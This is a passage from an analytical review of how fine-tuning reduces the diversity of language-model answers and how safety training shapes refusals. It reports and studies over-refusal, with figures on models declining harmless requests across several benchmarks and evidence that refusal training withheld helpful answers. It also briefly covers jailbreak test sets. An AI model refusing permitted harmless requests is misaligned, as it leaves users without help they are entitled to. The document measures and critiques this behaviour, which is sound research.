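Karouzos and colleagues made that comparison with 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One is the base model. Three are successive stages of Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three are stages of Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, come from applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

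Think first learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the resulting model and trained on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.

Each model completed 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered each prompt 16 times. For Think, the researchers removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows the change in average embedding distance between answers as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

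| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | The only stage | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as diverse as about 3.4 completely different ones, while 16 from either finished model were as diverse as about 1.8.

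Instruct began from a model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and its own supervised fine-tuning recovered 40% of that loss on the median task. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase diversity as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number and variety of teachers. That is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as whether they contain reasoning.

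DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had less left. The two ended at about the same level even though they had narrowed at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model narrows and how sharply, but not how narrow it ends up. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

RL-Zero's 93% does not show whether reinforcement learning can improve a model without narrowing it, because most of the RL-Zero models improved very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 49.8% and 61.0% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

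Losses varied widely by task. On geometry problems, Think kept 62% of the base model's diversity and Instruct kept 51%. On questions from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, both kept only 22%. For stories, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Think's stories became more similar despite using more varied wording, which raised the vocabulary measure from 0.23 to 0.80.

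Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike because it wrote out its reasoning. They gave the model an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer at once. They report that this never restored diversity, apart from a slight increase for stories, but their own results for summaries contradict this. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. The claim does hold for mathematics, where the answers stayed as alike as before and accuracy fell sharply.

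The figures also depend on the sampling settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues tested the base model at a temperature of 1.0 and found that lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduced its diversity by about 11%, far less than fine-tuning did. They did not report the same check for the fine-tuned models. The results therefore describe output at one common setting and do not show how much diversity a higher temperature or a different prompt would restore.

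A 62% fall in average embedding distance does not mean that 62% of the answers disappeared. Some of the base model's distance may also come from outputs that do not answer the request, like the Llama base model's film anecdote.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of safety training, because the training data mix safety examples with other examples, and none of the 15 tasks measures refusals.

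### How much of the loss was error

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones, if there were at least two. They count any loss of diversity among the correct answers as real narrowing and attribute the rest of the loss to the removal of errors.

Suppose a base model gives 16 answers. Eight are correct and lie 0.1 apart, and the eight wrong ones lie 0.5 from every other answer. Overall diversity, measured as the average distance over all pairs, is 0.41. If training makes all 16 answers correct and keeps correct answers 0.1 apart, diversity falls by three quarters even though correct answers are as varied as before. If training also moves correct answers closer, to 0.05 apart, diversity falls by 0.36, and 0.05 of that (14%) comes from correct answers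 becoming more alike.

By this method, narrowing explained 83% of the loss on IFEval, whose instructions include requirements that a program can check, and 57% to 64% on the three mathematics tasks. For two sets of short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues give 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The next table applies the same calculation to their average distances for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

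| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct answers | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct answers | Share of the loss due to narrowing | Fall among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% | 53% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% | 52% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% | 45% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% | 70% |
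| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% | 40% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% | 26% |

Most of these shares are close to the published ones, and the small differences may come from how the researchers averaged over models or prompts. For MBPP, however, the averages give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, compared with 38% in the text. Removed errors make up the remaining 38% in Instruct, so the paper may have swapped the two shares. On five of the six tasks, then, most of the measured loss was narrowing among correct answers.

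The last column shows how much more alike the correct answers became, which is separate from the share of the total diversity loss that this narrowing accounts for. That share is low on HumanEval mainly because the base model's wrong programs were so varied. MBPP had the largest fall in diversity among correct answers, even though narrowing accounts for less of its total loss than it does on IFEval.

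The HumanEval result is also unreliable. In one table the base model solves 1.6% of the problems on the first attempt and 14% within 16 attempts. In another its average accuracy is 18%, which cannot be right if it solved only 14% of the problems at all. Either way, the base model's figure for correct programs rests on few problems. About 30% of the HumanEval text also appears in the examples used for Instruct's supervised fine-tuning, and a model that remembers a solution will tend to repeat it.

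A related problem on the other tasks is that the average for correct answers includes only prompts on which a model was right at least twice. The base model meets that condition on fewer prompts, which are probably easier. If easy problems have fewer natural solutions, its correct answers look less varied than they would on the full set, and the method understates the narrowing. The Vendi score adds a similar bias because a larger set of correct answers can reach a higher score. On GSM8K, the base model scored 1.7 with an average of 8.5 correct answers, and the finished models scored 1.3 to 1.5 with around 13 to 15.

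Embeddings made for ordinary prose may also miss differences between programs, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs, using a distance that is 0 when two programs share all their parts and 1 when they share none. On MBPP, the distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it stayed at 0.59 in Instruct and fell to 0.53 in Think. They contrast Think's 0.53 on HumanEval with 0.89 on MBPP from models without supervised fine-tuning, but comparing scores from different benchmarks exaggerates the difference.

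Accuracy can rise without correct answers becoming more alike. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 52% in the base model to 77% in Instruct after DPO, while the average distance between correct answers barely changed, from 0.135 to 0.137. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by only three more points and cut the distance by nearly half, to 0.074.

Models with the same accuracy can also differ in variety. On algebra, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both got about 49% right, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as far apart (0.119 against 0.055). Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think. This suggests that the RL-Zero model's errors were less consistent, so a vote could correct more of them.

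An increase in overall diversity can hide a loss of diversity among correct programs. This happened with RL-Zero-Code 3.1, which trained for longer than the first coding version and solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, far more than the base model. The average distance between all its programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, while the distance between its correct ones fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

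Most of the tasks that lost the most diversity have outputs that no program can sort into valid and invalid, such as stories, news summaries and answers to contested questions. A judge model chose the finished models' stories over the base model's about 97% of the time, so the typical story improved. But comparing single stories cannot show whether the plots that became rare were worse than the ones that remained.

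### Whether reinforcement learning loses correct solutions

A model might also lose the ability to solve some problems. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that base models solve more problems than their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts. On that account, training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but unable to solve some that it used to solve only occasionally.

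The results in earlier sections are mixed. In the Lean experiment, GRPO reduced coverage but another method increased it. Reinforcement learning did not reduce coverage on the graph-colouring puzzles that Wu and colleagues studied.

The Olmo 3 models provide a further test, though only up to 16 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at least once.

| Task | Base | Instruct before reinforcement learning | Instruct after | Think before | Think after |
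|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, algebra | 75.6 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| MATH, geometry | 50.3 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| HumanEval | 14.0 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | 54.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 52.8 | 58.0 |
| IFEval | 74.1 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 91.7 |
| CRUXEval | 61.0 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.5 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 13.8 | 19.3 |

Reinforcement learning reduced coverage, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts, by more than two points in only one case. On CRUXEval, which tests predicting a program's output, Instruct's coverage fell from 84.5% to 76.2%. Its first-attempt accuracy also fell, from 32.9% to 18.0%, so the loss of coverage brought no gain in reliability. On geometry, Instruct improved on both measures, with first-attempt accuracy rising from 23.0% to 42.6%.

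TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, was the only benchmark on which both finished models solved clearly fewer problems than the base model. First-attempt accuracy did not improve there either, at 10.0% for the base model and about 8% for the finished models. Once a model settles on a popular misconception, further attempts mostly repeat it, so narrowing in this case removed correct answers while the error remained.

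The six RL-Zero models are the most relevant to the dispute because they differ from the base model only in having undergone reinforcement learning. Within 16 attempts, they solved 77.4% to 80.8% of the algebra problems, compared with 75.6% for the base model, and 51.6% to 57.8% of the geometry problems, compared with 50.3%. The smallest gains could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a loss.

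The test cannot settle the dispute, which is about rare successes that 16 attempts will usually miss. The results show only that first attempts improved without the loss of solutions common enough to appear in 16 attempts.

A model can solve more problems while giving less varied answers to each one. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. But within 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. Think gained less from additional attempts because they more often repeated its first.

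### Other ways to count valid variety

Comparing whole answers can overstate the loss of diversity if each answer contains more after tuning. Lake and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that an aligned model's answer often merges information that a base model would spread over many answers. Suppose a base model argues for the death penalty in half its answers and against it in the other half, while the aligned model sets out both arguments every time. The aligned model would score as much less diverse on the average distance between answers, even though a person who reads only one of its answers learns more.

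This explanation may well account for some of the large fall in diversity on contested questions. It matters less for mathematics and code, where the narrowing was among different correct solutions to the same problem. It does not apply when someone asks for one job, one name or one story, because a model cannot merge the alternatives into a single reply.

Karouzos and colleagues also cite Shypula and colleagues, who found in 2025 that preference-tuned models have more diversity among high-quality outputs. This can be true even when each pair of good answers becomes more alike. For example, a base model that gives two good answers in 16 can offer at most two good ideas, while a tuned model that gives 15 may offer four and repeat each several times. On HumanEval, the base model produced no correct program for 86% of the problems, so tuning could not reduce the variety of correct programs for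 those problems.

Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers valid variety depends on how variety is measured. The number of good ideas in a fixed number of samples can rise just because more of the samples are good. Having more good samples does not in itself increase the distance between two good answers, and on Olmo 3 that distance usually fell.

Jain and colleagues counted functionally different answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with DPO or GRPO, using about 10,000 prompts, a reward model and two strengths of KL penalty for each method. They report that functional diversity did not collapse and sometimes rose. The runs were exploratory, and a single language model served as the judge. The starting model had already been fine-tuned, so the main loss may have come earlier. Olmo's Think line is consistent with this, since DPO reduced diversity little after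 supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed the model's output.

Jain and colleagues also counted how many of five answers from existing chat models were functionally different. The table gives averages at a temperature of 1.0.

| Model | Questions with one correct answer | Questions with many correct answers | Creative writing | Advice and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.11 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
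| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.55 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.45 | 2.38 | 2.22 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.68 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 1.52 |

GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral varied most on factual questions, where at most one of their answers could be right, and least on requests for advice, where many could be. The factual questions are hard, such as which fish is named after a particular scientist, so a model that has not learned the answer has to guess. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if fine-tuning removed only errors. In that case, there should be little variety on questions with one correct answer and plenty on requests for stories or advice.

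The second column shows that models could often still give rare answers. A model asked to name a Spanish-speaking country tends to name the same one each time. But when Jain and colleagues explicitly asked for different answers to such questions, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini averaged between 4.94 and 5 different answers out of five.

### Losing a reasonable view

Without a checker, researchers can test whether fine-tuning removes valid answers by using questions that have two reasonable answers. Dierking and colleagues took everyday decisions from a dataset built around six cultural values. Each question offers two actions, one for each side of a value, such as putting the group first or putting the individual first.

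The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of every value, which gave twelve runs per model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. To see whether the effect would spread to questions outside the training data, they held out a third of the questions on most subjects and all the questions about work and family.

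With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions early in the first pass through the data. They did so even when they had originally preferred the other side, and even on subjects left out of the training. The answers that became rare were valid by design, so removing errors cannot explain the loss of diversity.

A one-sided default may do little harm if a user can still ask for the other view. Dierking and colleagues therefore told the models which principle to follow and counted a question as a success only if the model could take either side on request. The models did this well at first but got steadily worse as training continued. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made them harder to steer after the same number of training steps. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a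 view after they had stopped choosing it from two options.

The researchers then asked whether the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, or could tell but would not give it. In a separate test, they described a view and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed this test. Cases where it recognised the right answer but did not give it were much less common.

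By the end of training, Llama-3.1 scored close to zero on both tests. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained it to recognise which answer expressed which view, without training it to adopt either. Both scores rose above 90% on held-out questions, and the model mostly kept its one-sided default. The ability to give the other answer was therefore easy to restore, even though ordinary instructions had almost stopped producing that answer. But the two tests used similar wording, so some of the recovery may have come from practice at that kind of question.

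Dierking and colleagues caution that their setup does not represent deployed models, whose training combines many aims. Most of their runs used a training signal that always favoured one side, which is much stronger than the mixed preferences of many people. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can suppress a legitimate view and make it hard to obtain on request, but it does not establish how often ordinary training does this.

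## Refusals on harmful and harmless prompts

Refusals are the most direct result of safety training, but the Olmo 3 comparison did not measure them. Safety training could reduce variety by making a model's refusals sound alike, by making it refuse harmless requests, or by making its answers to harmless requests more alike.

Refusing harmful requests uniformly removes almost no valid answers. If a model declines a thousand requests for poison recipes in the same words, users lose only other wordings of the refusal. When a model refuses a harmless request, the user loses every good answer to it. If a model names the same job every time it is asked for one, users have almost no chance of getting other valid answers, such as "teacher" or "doctor". A diversity score averaged over all prompts would not distinguish between these losses.

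### Refusals that sound alike

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary prompts from a safety dataset to two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They counted how often each five-word opening occurred in the replies. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies to ordinary prompts but more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful prompts began "I cannot provide information". Any greater similarity among the harmful prompts could hardly explain so large a difference.

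Token probabilities show a similar pattern. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao et al., 2025) tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. In Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy per token was 0.48 for safe refusals and 1.16 for harmful replies. The other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Some of the gap may arise because harmful replies are unusual text for these models, so a comparison with harmless answers would be more informative.

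Counting refusals by matching a reply's opening words to stock refusal phrases can give a rate that is too high or too low. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared this method with two judge models that read the replies. For GPT-5 mini, matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the judges agreed that only 20.9% of replies were refusals, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 phrases its refusals more conversationally, so matching found only 7.0% where the judges found 11.5%.

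Zhang and colleagues argue that models learn a fixed refusal much as they learn any arbitrary string. They trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, with a fixed, unrelated sentence, or with safe replies written for each prompt. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced either fixed string almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts it had not seen in training. It matched the prompt-specific replies much less closely, but this comparison means little because the score measured shared wording, and a good reply to a given prompt can be worded in many ways.

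Their gradient measurements are more informative. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that a training example would make to the model. On a batch of four harmful prompts, the gradient at the model's output layer had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence and 7.3 for the specific replies. The specific replies were already close to what the model might have written, while the fixed refusal was about as far from it as the unrelated sentence.

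To test how long the safe behaviour lasted, researchers trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe replies, then on 10,000 more ordinary examples. The table gives the percentage of replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that were harmful.

| Model | Stock refusals, after safety training | Stock refusals, after further training | Specific replies, after safety training | Specific replies, after further training |
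|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Models trained on specific replies ended up safer than those trained on stock refusals in all three cases, by 16 to 19 percentage points. However, only Llama-3-8B clearly lost less of its safety with specific replies. Qwen2.5-7B lost slightly more with specific replies than with stock refusals (30 points against 26), and the version trained on specific replies ended up safer only because it had started safer. When the researchers instead continued training Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, its refusal rate fell from 68% to 34% with specific replies and from 61% to 16% with stock refusals.

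The advantage also depends on how one defines a harmful reply. On Llama-3-8B, specific replies led to fewer answers with usable harmful content (20.8% against 23.5%), but to more harmful answers under a stricter test that counted only more detailed content (5.2% against 4.0%).

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical reason why uniform behaviour might be easy to undo. They calculate how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of an acceptable reply. Part of that change pushes the model back towards its earlier behaviour. In the simplest version of the theory, when nearly all replies are already acceptable, this push is roughly proportional to

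Σ p_i²,

where p_i is the probability of each possible next token among acceptable replies. If every acceptable reply continues with the same token, the sum is 1. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is 0.1, and the push is ten times weaker. The theory assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays fairly stable, and Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning runs with more and less varied data behaved as it predicts.

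A model does not need uniform refusals to be safe, then. In these experiments, the more varied safe replies usually gave better protection.

### How stock wording can cause false refusals

Uniform wording would still matter if it led models to refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on replies opening with a stock refusal and then declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. A model trained on explanations without the stock refusal gave the instructions and still declined to help blow up a house.

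Base models were fine-tuned on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and only the way the safety replies declined was changed. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that look dangerous. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Form of the safety replies | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest, OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
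| Reason, then a stock refusal | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Stock refusal only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason that names the request | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

Moving the stock refusal from the start of the reply to the end cut false refusals on XSTest from 61% to 40%, with almost no change in harmful answers. Both versions of the training data contained refusals of the same requests for the same reasons, so the extra false refusals did not come from a stricter policy. Kim and Kim attribute them to the stock phrase becoming tied to surface cues, such as the words "blow up", instead of to the meaning of the request.

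With reasons that named the request, Mistral-7B answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts (83%, up from 49%) but also more of the harmful requests (6% to 8%, up from at most 1%). On four harder sets that include jailbreak attempts, replies with only a reason were about as safe as those with a stock refusal and a reason.

Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit on XSTest. Their Llama-3-8B model refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts after training on stock refusals and 9.6% after training on specific replies. Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. Zhang's team used nine ordinary examples for every safety example, while Kim and Kim used four, and about a ninth as many ordinary examples in total. Kim and Kim also counted partial and overly cautious answers as refusals. Stock refusals may increase refusals of harmless prompts most when a model has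 seen few examples of answering such prompts.

### The trade-off as a curve

Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on d for harmful ones. A higher threshold means fewer false refusals but more answers to harmful requests. The table compares a model with d = 2 and one with d = 3, which separates the two kinds of request more reliably.

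| Threshold | Harmless requests refused by either model | Harmful requests answered, d = 2 | Harmful requests answered, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 16% |

Plotting a model's harmful answers against its false refusals gives a downward-sloping curve. Changing the refusal threshold moves the model along this curve, reducing one kind of error and increasing the other. A model that is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones has a lower curve, so both kinds of error can fall together. The trade-off arises because the scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap, not because tell-tales are missing, and the theorems set no limit on how small that overlap can become.

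Comparing different models can hide the trade-off. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models, most of them from earlier generations, refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones. They found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). These are five of their results on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones.

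| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B and Airavata-7B on both measures, so those two models refused more without being safer. Each model could still face a trade-off between refusing less and staying safe, because models with different trade-off curves can show no correlation as a group. The figures for unsafe replies are less certain than those for refusals, since the two judge models disagreed about them much more.

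Jordan's measurements from August 2026 cover more recent models. Six production models each received 7,664 prompts from public test sets, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges classified it as one. The next table gives the percentage refused on two harmless sets and two harmful ones. The second row for Opus 5 also counts requests that a separate classifier blocked before or during the reply. The other rows leave out such blocks, which were much rarer.

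| Model | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, written refusals | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, with blocks | 23.6 | 28.7 | 97.1 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 | 91.6 |
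| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 82.2 |

Models that refused fewer harmless prompts also tended to refuse fewer harmful ones. Haiku 4.5 refused the most prompts of every kind, while the two models with the fewest false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, also refused the fewest harmful prompts. But Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four sets, assuming every harmful prompt should be refused.

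That assumption is too strict, because a model can reply to a harmful request without giving harmful help, for example by offering general safety information. The refusal rates in the harmful columns therefore don't show how often models complied.

The classifier blocked about three quarters of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Opus 5 did not answer. Safety fine-tuning of the model did not cause those blocks, although the model might have refused some of those prompts itself. These models gave written refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between them.

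Jordan also took each prompt outside the harmful sets that a model had refused and repeated it four times. Most refusals were stable, but 2% to 15% of the prompts, depending on the model, now drew both refusals and other replies. These shares depend heavily on how one treats cases where the judges disagreed. Even so, some false refusals happen by chance, and the user could get an answer by asking again.

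### Whether newer models do better on both

Anthropic's own tests of successive Claude models suggest a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with harmless ones. On cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. It also helped most often with harmless security tasks and with dual-use ones, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

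Anthropic reported that Opus 5 replied safely to harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models, which would mean a lower curve. Jordan's results are less favourable when they include the classifier, because only Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini then failed to answer more of the harmless prompts than Opus 5 did.

Developers can also improve the tradeoff between blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones while still erring on the side of caution. Anthropic gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless uses, but these classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

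The clearest recent improvement appears in outside testing, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which tracks models' responses to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless or borderline. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of the harmless prompts to answering 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. In earlier tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 46% to 74%, with no clear change on harmless ones. Grok 4.7 showed a trade-off instead, refusing fewer hazardous prompts (about 80%, down from 88.5%) and answering slightly more harmless ones.

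SecureBio attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks outside the model. The gain for Opus 5.5 therefore shows that a whole system can answer more harmless questions while staying almost as safe, but it does not show that safety fine-tuning has improved.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single score, with more weight on the refusals. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. A combined score can rise through gains on either measure, so both rates are still needed to tell whether a model has improved the trade-off between them or only gained on one at the expense of the other.

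### From refusals to safe completions

A model trained only to comply or refuse has no good response to a request it could safely answer in part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5 to allow such answers. Earlier training had focused on whether the request seemed malicious, so the same question could get a full answer or a flat refusal depending on its wording. The new training focuses on whether the answer is safe. When asked how car thieves work, for instance, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but not usable instructions.

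During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s.

Suppose usable instructions score h = 1 and s = 0, a stock refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. Under Latif and colleagues' reward, refusing a harmful request earned full marks for the answer. Under the reward in this example, a refusal scores high only if it helps the user in some other way, such as by explaining the problem or suggesting an alternative. This is close to the rule for the formal refusal symbol, which the learner should use only when it has no new safe string left to print.

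OpenAI compared two models that differed only in the type of safety training: one was trained to refuse, the other to give safe completions. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The safe-completion model gave more safe answers than the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts and was about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Among the safe answers, those from the safe-completion model were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more helpful by over one point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious ones.

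The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects how the scale scores refusals. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with general safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3, so the model could gain a point or more by refusing more helpfully. The gains on harmless and dual-use prompts matter more for judging whether the model produces valid content.

People who did not see OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions about 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the answers from the model trained on safe completions as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and called the rest ties. GPT-5 also beat the older o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, by 90% to 85% on safety and by 56% to 32% on helpfulness, but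 those two models differ in many other ways.

The mistakes also became less serious. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the controlled comparison, the new method was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

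The controlled comparison is strong evidence that refusal training had made models withhold helpful answers without a matching gain in safety. It covers OpenAI's own models and prompts, and it measures the quality of answers, not how many different answers a model can give. OpenAI has kept the approach. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has separate sections on safe completions for users in general and for users under 18.

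### Whether safety data narrow other answers

There is little direct evidence on whether training on safety data makes a model's answers to harmless requests more alike. A clean test would be to train copies of one base model on the same general data, with and without safety examples, and count the different good answers each copy gives to harmless prompts. The experiments above control some of these conditions but mostly measure the quality of the answers.

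Zhang and colleagues counted opening words and found that the refusal template had not spread to ordinary replies, which is slightly reassuring. But different prompts call for different openings, so the count does not measure how much a model varies its answers to one prompt. They also compared replies to ordinary prompts with reference answers and found that the type of safety reply used in training made little difference. However, every version had received the same number of safety examples, and similarity to one reference answer does not measure variety.

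Kim and Kim's experiment has the same limits. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning ranged from 53.3% to 54.1% across three forms of safety reply on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 46.2% to 47.7% on Mistral-7B. Those tests give credit for one correct answer per question, so a model could keep its score even if it could write a story in only one way.

Shen and colleagues' method seems especially likely to narrow a model's range of answers, because it directly rewards low entropy. They trained chat models on 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, favouring the answers each model was most confident about. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of resisting jailbreaks rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Its score on mathematics problems rose from 49.0% to 51.2%, and its rating on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, rose from 50.0% to 51.9%. Rewarding confident refusals therefore did not make ordinary answers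 worse by these measures, but a model can score well on them by giving the same good answer every time.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO did more damage in that comparison, cutting the AlpacaEval rating to 19.1% and 31.7% respectively, while RLHF raised it slightly, to 52.4%. Because the results varied so much by method, the losses may come from weak example answers or the way the model learned from them, rather than from safety training itself.

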